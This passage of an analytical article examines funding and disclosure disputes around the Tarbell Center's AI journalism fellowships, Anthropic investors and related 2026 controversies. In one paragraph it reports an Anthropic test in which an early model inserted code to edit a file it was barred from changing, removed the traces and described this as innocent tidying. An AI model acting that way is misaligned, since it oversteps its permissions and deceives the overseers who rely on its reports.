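When a placement ends, a fellow's next income could come from a Tarbell extension or grant, from Transformer, or from a job outside journalism that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism considers impactful. Fellows who hope for any of these may avoid offending the people who offer them, even without being told to. Scott and colleagues cite a study of investigative outlets in Africa that calls the similar fear that a funder will not renew a grant "passive editorial interference".

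Fellows also have an opposing incentive, because those who want a staff job at a major outlet need a reputation for independence. Tarbell could help show which incentive is stronger by publishing where every fellow went next, and researchers could search the fellows' work for critical reporting on AI safety groups and their donors. Stories critical of OpenAI are not enough to show this, because they may please the donors as well as serve the public. The stories critical of Anthropic that Tani mentions are more useful evidence, since Anthropic is the AI company closest to the safety movement.

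### Research on foundation-funded journalism

Scott and colleagues studied the effects of similar funding on nonprofit international news, carrying out 74 interviews in 2017. They spoke to representatives of ten foundations, 47 people at 13 news outlets, and nine intermediaries that, like Tarbell, pass foundations' money on to journalists.

The foundations generally did not try to influence individual stories, and some would not advertise their priorities for fear that newsrooms would follow them. But their money still changed the journalism. Journalists spent more time on fundraising and administration, began to think of their work more in terms of outcomes, and organised their coverage around the themes that foundations supported. Trafficking, global health and development received the most support, while human rights and press freedom received less.

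Scott and colleagues explain the themes as a compromise. A foundation that wants change in some area can fund coverage of it and let the journalists choose the stories, so both sides can say that editorial independence is intact. Tarbell funds AI coverage in much the same way. But the outlets in the study relied heavily on foundations, and the researchers expected weaker effects at newsrooms that depended less on foundation money. Bloomberg would survive without a Tarbell fellow, but the fellow relies on Tarbell for a salary and so is closer to the situation of the journalists in the study.

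*The New Advertisers* (Ferrucci and Nelson, 2019) reached a somewhat different conclusion from interviews with seven foundation employees and 37 journalists at 30 American nonprofit newsrooms. Ferrucci and Nelson wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that the funding had not pushed journalists towards or away from particular topics, but had changed their methods by encouraging them to adopt new technologies and involve their audiences more. One journalist described feeling forced to use an engagement platform that a funder had paid for. The journalists were describing their own perceptions, and may not have noticed pressure they had grown used to.

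The two studies probably differ because the funders had different aims. Many of the foundations that Scott and colleagues studied wanted progress on a particular issue, such as health. Ferrucci and Nelson interviewed staff at foundations that were mainly trying to find a future for journalism. Tarbell's largest donors care about an issue, so the study by Scott and colleagues is the better guide to the effects their funding might have.

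Pew Research Center's *Non-Profit News* examined published stories instead of asking journalists. It found that the topics covered at the more political sites were related to their funders' values. The workings of state government accounted for nearly a quarter of stories at the Watchdog.org sites but were not among the top ten topics at the American Independent News sites, which gave more space to traditional liberal concerns such as the environment and labour. This does not show that money changed anyone's choices, because funders may have supported sites that already shared their interests. A Tarbell fellow joins a newsroom with its own editors and priorities, so any effect should be smaller.

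Tarbell's arrangement is common. Preston and colleagues found that 57% of journalism funders had paid for news in areas where they were also trying to influence policy or public behaviour. In the same survey, 83% of for-profit outlets and 92% of nonprofit ones said funders never saw the work they supported before publication. This is reassuring, though the outlets were describing their own conduct.

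Preston and colleagues also warned that the risks grow when a grant covers a single topic, when the funder campaigns on that topic, or when the recipient lacks a mix of funders. Tarbell covers a single topic and depends heavily on Coefficient, which also supports policy work on AI. Most host newsrooms have other funding, which makes them much harder to pressure than Tarbell.

Lincoln concluded that the evidence on journalists' autonomy is conflicting and that researchers have done too little to compare foundation-funded stories with commercial newsrooms' stories on the same subjects. Supporting the Examiner's accusation would require such a comparison.

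### OpenAI's journalism money and the Horizon fellowships

AI companies also fund journalism. OpenAI and Microsoft have supported a programme at the Lenfest Institute, and OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project. Both organisations help finance local news, and the AI companies' money mainly helps newsrooms use AI.

As with Tarbell, funders with an interest in AI give money to newsrooms through an intermediary, and newsrooms short of money have reason to keep the funders happy. OpenAI's conflict of interest is in one way more direct, because those newsrooms may need to investigate the company itself. Technology companies have supported news outlets before. Preston and colleagues found that, among for-profit outlets that had received philanthropic support, 52% had taken part in the Google News Initiative and 36% had received money from Facebook's journalism project.

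The comparison fails because the money pays for different work. A Tarbell fellow is paid to cover AI, whereas a grant to build a tool for searching archives does not pay anyone to write about OpenAI. OpenAI's money is more likely to have the effect Ferrucci and Nelson found, which is that newsrooms adopt a technology because somebody will pay for it. Lincoln cites similar research, which argues that Google's innovation grants favoured approaches that suited Google's own business. Still, the standard OpenAI applied to NBC should apply to its own money too, so a newsroom that uses OpenAI's funding should tell readers when it reports on the company.

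Critics more often compare Tarbell with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government offices and think tanks in Washington. According to Tani, Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon and that Horizon's fellows were working on AI in Democratic senators' offices. The Washington Examiner later reported that the fellows sometimes worked on policy that affected effective altruists' goals.

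The two programmes share a major donor and use a similar method. Each offers a specialist to an institution that is short of expertise, pays for the placement, and leaves the institution in charge of the work. The objections about selection, training and future jobs therefore apply to both. The resemblance comes partly from Training for Good's policy fellowship.

But a policy fellow in a Senate office can help write a law, and much of the fellow's advice never becomes public, so the people it affects may never learn of it. A reporter has no such power, and competitors, readers and the companies covered can check the published work. OpenAI could read the NBC story, find out who had paid its author and complain. Journalists, however, depend more on appearing independent. A senator's staff are supposed to advance the senator's agenda, while NBC's readers expect its reporters to have none, so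 an undisclosed funder damages a newsroom's credibility more than a Senate office's.

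## The 2026 disputes over disclosure and donors who hold Anthropic shares

In 2025 critics of the Tarbell Center objected mainly to its donors' beliefs. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the broadest charge that November, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he meant a $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruist billionaires, with money from Moskovitz and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

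In 2026, criticism shifted from the donors' beliefs to their investments. Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Tarbell was paying reporters who covered Anthropic and its competitors.

The Washington Examiner's coverage shifted in the same way. Its 2025 review described tech donors shaping coverage of their "pet issue". On 17 September 2026 it published a report by Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The report covered Tarbell's fellows as part of a broader claim that allies of Anthropic were backing the organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. "Allies" is a looser word than "investors" and can include friends, relatives and former colleagues as well as people who would profit.

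Anthropic's approaching stock market listing probably helped the new complaint spread. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and a listing gives early investors' shares a public price. A financial interest is also easier to explain than an ideology. Journalists have long treated shares in a company as a conflict of interest, but they have no settled rule for a donor who thinks AI might be dangerous.

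### The argument from shareholdings

The critics argue that coverage by Tarbell-funded reporters may favour Anthropic, because Tarbell pays reporters who cover the company and its rivals, and two of Tarbell's funders, Moskovitz and Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. That does not show how many shares either man still holds, or whether he has passed them to a charity. Anthropic's filing may not show this either, because American rules require a company to name outside shareholders only if they own more than 5% of its voting stock.

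Who owns the shares matters less than it might seem, because Tarbell relies on Coefficient's grants and could gain from Anthropic's success even if no donor made a personal profit. A higher share price would make Moskovitz richer if he owns the shares, or give his philanthropy more money to grant if it owns them.

Tarbell's main donor also has a personal connection to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, so the foundation once had a close connection to Anthropic's main rival too.

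Donations from Coefficient and Tallinn make up nearly all of Tarbell's recorded income, and Tarbell pays people who write about Anthropic and OpenAI.

The last step in the argument is that the payments influence the coverage. Moskovitz and Tallinn were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so their shares did not create their interest in the subject. The shares could still make them more forgiving of Anthropic than of OpenAI, and people who depend on their grants might adopt that preference without anyone mentioning it.

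The complaint about donors' beliefs implies that fellows will write alarming articles about every leading AI company, including Anthropic, while the complaint about donors' shares implies that fellows will be easier on Anthropic than on its competitors. A run of tough stories about Anthropic would therefore fit the first complaint but count against the second.

Some critics could avoid this test by arguing that any alarm about AI helps Anthropic, because the company presents itself as the careful one. Crozier's headline hints at this argument. It has some merit, since a reputation for safety is worth more when people are frightened. But if alarming and friendly stories both count as helping Anthropic, almost nothing a fellow writes could count against the theory. The most useful evidence is therefore coverage that questions Anthropic's own safety claims, because it damages the reputation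 the company is supposed to profit from.

Transformer published an article of this kind on 8 April 2026, headlined "Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules — and tries to hide it". Its reporter Celia Ford wrote that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly. She reported that Anthropic called Mythos its best-aligned model, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions, and also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released.

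Ford then described a test in which an early version of the model inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file it was not supposed to change. It removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Anthropic's researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity that they associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. A tool that turns such activity into words labelled the removal a "cleanup to avoid detection".

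A donor who wanted to flatter Anthropic would not have chosen that headline. But the facts came from Anthropic's own 244-page report and its researchers, and a company can get credit for candour by publishing embarrassing results. An investigation that uncovered something Anthropic wanted to hide would be stronger evidence of independence. The article is also little evidence about the fellows, because Ford works for Transformer and not for a host newsroom. The best evidence about them is still Tani's finding in 2025 that some of their stories were critical of Anthropic.

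These examples rule out the crude version of the charge, that Tarbell's money buys Anthropic protection from criticism, but fellows could still favour the company in milder ways. For example, they might criticise Anthropic when it publishes bad news about itself but investigate OpenAI more thoroughly. Researchers could test for this by picking similar events at the two companies, such as a safety lapse or a lobbying campaign, and comparing how quickly and thoroughly fellows and their desk colleagues reported each one. Counting negative stories about each company would not reveal such a preference, because one company may have had a worse year.

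### Fox News and newsroom disclosure

On 4 August 2026, Fox News reported that TIME, The Verge and other outlets were not disclosing that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor funded their AI reporters (Briceno, 2026, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*). Some of the outlets were covering both OpenAI and Claude. The report centred on disclosure, which a newsroom may owe its readers even if a conflict of interest has not biased its coverage.

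The placements were public. The Tarbell Center's fellowship page lists TIME as a past host, and Semafor had written about the programme's work with TIME and The Verge eight months earlier. But someone reading an article about Claude is unlikely to look up who pays its author, and a reader who has never heard of Tarbell would not know to check its website.

Fox was asking for two disclosures, and the easier one to justify is telling readers who pays the reporter, which NBC eventually did in 2025. The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that reports on women, accepts donations to support coverage of particular topics and promises to note that funding alongside the published work. A host that takes a fellow to cover AI at Tarbell's expense is in much the same position. Since a small newsroom considered this rule practical enough to adopt, larger ones such as TIME and The Verge could manage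 it too.

Telling readers what the payer's donors own is harder. Donors may have hundreds of investments, and no editor can check them all against every story. Anthropic is a special case, because AI reporters write about it or its competitors constantly and one foundation dominates Tarbell's income. A standard note could cover it:

> The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays this reporter's salary. Its largest donor is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.

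The disclosure note should also appear on stories about OpenAI and Google, since an Anthropic shareholder may benefit when a rival looks bad. Some readers would take it as an admission that the donor had shaped the article, so the host newsroom could add a sentence saying who edited the piece. That drawback seems minor compared with readers learning about the money from a hostile news report, which makes an ordinary arrangement look like something the newsroom was hiding.

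If Tarbell required a note like this for every placement, instead of only asking for disclosure, readers would see the same information at every host, and fellows would not have to raise an awkward subject with a new editor. But some newsrooms might refuse fellows on those terms.

In September, Bolt (2026), writing for the conservative site Townhall, extended the complaint from individual reporters to a whole magazine. *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* accused TIME of running an alarmist cover about AI without revealing the funding ties behind it. If a Tarbell fellow or grant contributed to a cover story, TIME should say so in the story. If the only connection is that TIME has hosted fellows, Bolt's standard would require a funding note on everything the magazine publishes about AI, which is more than most newsrooms do for their advertisers. That standard isn't absurd, though,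 because a free reporter saves the whole newsroom money.

### Transformer's editorial on Jensen Huang

Tarbell's critics have also drawn attention to its own publication, Transformer. On 9 November 2026 its editor called for the resignation of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had just admitted to an affair. According to Hashim (2026), in *Jensen Huang should resign*, people widely believed that the affair was with a former senior executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, and that the US government suspected the executive of being a Chinese spy.

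Nvidia's board had promised an investigation the day before and said it had confidence in Huang. Hashim argued that the board already knew enough. Nvidia's code of conduct requires employees to avoid conflicts of interest and to withdraw from decisions affected by one, and nobody outside the company knew whether Huang had done so. Huang had also told Bloomberg on 29 October that his dealings with the executive were "completely normal", which Hashim thought had misled investors and the public. The suspicion of spying made the situation worse, but Hashim thought Huang should go even if it proved unfounded.

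When a fellow writes for Bloomberg or TIME, an editor who does not work for Tarbell decides whether to publish, and has the outlet's reputation to protect. Nobody outside Tarbell has that role at Transformer, which published this editorial. According to Transformer's staff page, Hashim runs its newsroom, sits on Tarbell's leadership team and was previously head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. Transformer promises editorial independence and says that its work does not represent Tarbell's views, but that promise is harder to rely on when its editor helps to lead Tarbell.

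On the other hand, readers can see that Hashim's editorial is opinion and can judge his reasons. The risk that Tarbell will look like a campaigner is greater than the risk that Transformer will deceive them. A fellow who reports on Nvidia for a host newsroom now takes a salary from an organisation whose publication told Nvidia's chief executive to resign. If Nvidia dislikes the fellow's story, it can bring this up, much as OpenAI did with NBC.

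The editorial did not mention Transformer's funders, and the publication's rules did not require it to. Transformer promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on its funders or interviews people who work for them, but Nvidia is not a funder. The rules also forbid staff to own individual shares in companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI. They do not cover shares that a funder owns, so Transformer can write about Anthropic without mentioning that its main funder's founder was an early investor. Extending the disclosure rule to funders' known investments in AI companies would close this gap.

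It is also hard to see how the editorial helped anyone with a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic buys Nvidia's chips, and nine days before it was due to price its shares, Hashim called for Huang to go. Patience (2026) wrote in *No Leather Jacket Required* that AI chip rental companies that Nvidia had helped to finance were finding it harder to raise money in the days after Huang left. An investor hoping for a smooth listing had reason to want calm at Nvidia. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, which Nvidia has opposed, so it might welcome a weaker Huang for other reasons. But many people who own no Anthropic shares also support those controls.

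Huang resigned on 12 November, three days after the editorial. Nothing suggests that Hashim's piece caused this. It relied on facts that larger outlets had already published, and Transformer had only about 11,000 subscribers in April. Hashim thought the board might keep Huang. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) attributed the resignation to revelations of extramarital affairs, one with a suspected Chinese spy. Hashim had written about a single affair, so more had probably come out in those three days.

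Prominent business commentators writing after the resignation also thought Huang should stay out. George (2026), in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong*, credited Nvidia's board with recognizing a national security problem it had neglected. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) argued against his return in *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO*. The board reappointed him on 23 November anyway. Needham (2026), in *The extremely sordid resurrection of Jensen Huang*, attributed his return to pressure from President Trump, who called into a board meeting to demand it. Trump is therefore far more likely than Transformer to have influenced who ran Nvidia that month.

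### Jasmine Sun's essay on Anthropic

The last dispute of the year concerned Jasmine Sun, who was not a Tarbell fellow. The New York Times announced on 17 November that it had hired her to write for its opinion section, with a weekly newsletter on AI. The next day, when Anthropic was due to price its shares, the paper published her essay about a year of conversations with the company's employees. She discussed what they believed about AI safety and whether Anthropic could keep to its mission once it had public shareholders.

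The complaint about Sun's funding came from ZeroHedge, a financial blog with a reputation for conspiracy theories, so its details should be treated with caution. 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026) summarises the complaint and the replies in Chinese. In the first half of 2026, Sun reportedly received $50,000 through a residency for journalists run by Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. Omidyar Network also owned shares in Anthropic. Sun had separately received a grant from Tarbell. The Times essay did not mention the residency money or the Tarbell grant.

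Omidyar Network reportedly paid Sun directly while holding shares in Anthropic, the company she was writing about. If the dates are right, the residency fell within the year she spent talking to Anthropic's employees, so it may have helped support her while she gathered material for the essay. Omidyar Network replied that its resident journalists have complete editorial independence. Even so, the Times should have told readers about a recent payment of that size from a shareholder, especially on the day the shares were priced.

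Tarbell's connection is much weaker. Crosson said that Tarbell had not funded the Times essay, and that its grant had paid for an August story about data centres, which disclosed the support. The essay is linked to Anthropic only through that grant, Tarbell's funding from Coefficient, and Moskovitz's investment. Tarbell's reporting grants are also much smaller than the Omidyar payment. A careful editor might have mentioned the grant, since Sun was joining the Times to write about AI every week, but leaving it out was a much smaller lapse than leaving out the Omidyar payment.

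ZeroHedge did not report a response from the Times. It also brought up Transformer's editorial on Huang, although Sun had no part in it. Its figure for Coefficient's support of Tarbell came from Fox and covers only the older grants, so Tarbell depends on Coefficient more than its critics realised.

As other sites repeated the story, they stopped distinguishing between the funders. On 30 November, Strom (2026), in *NYTimes: Ignore That Anthropic Funding Behind Our New AI Opinion Writer*, described money from an Anthropic shareholder as money from Anthropic. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic paid Sun, or that either funder influenced what she wrote. Strom writes for Hot Air, which belongs to the same media group as Townhall, so his article does not independently confirm the wider charge.
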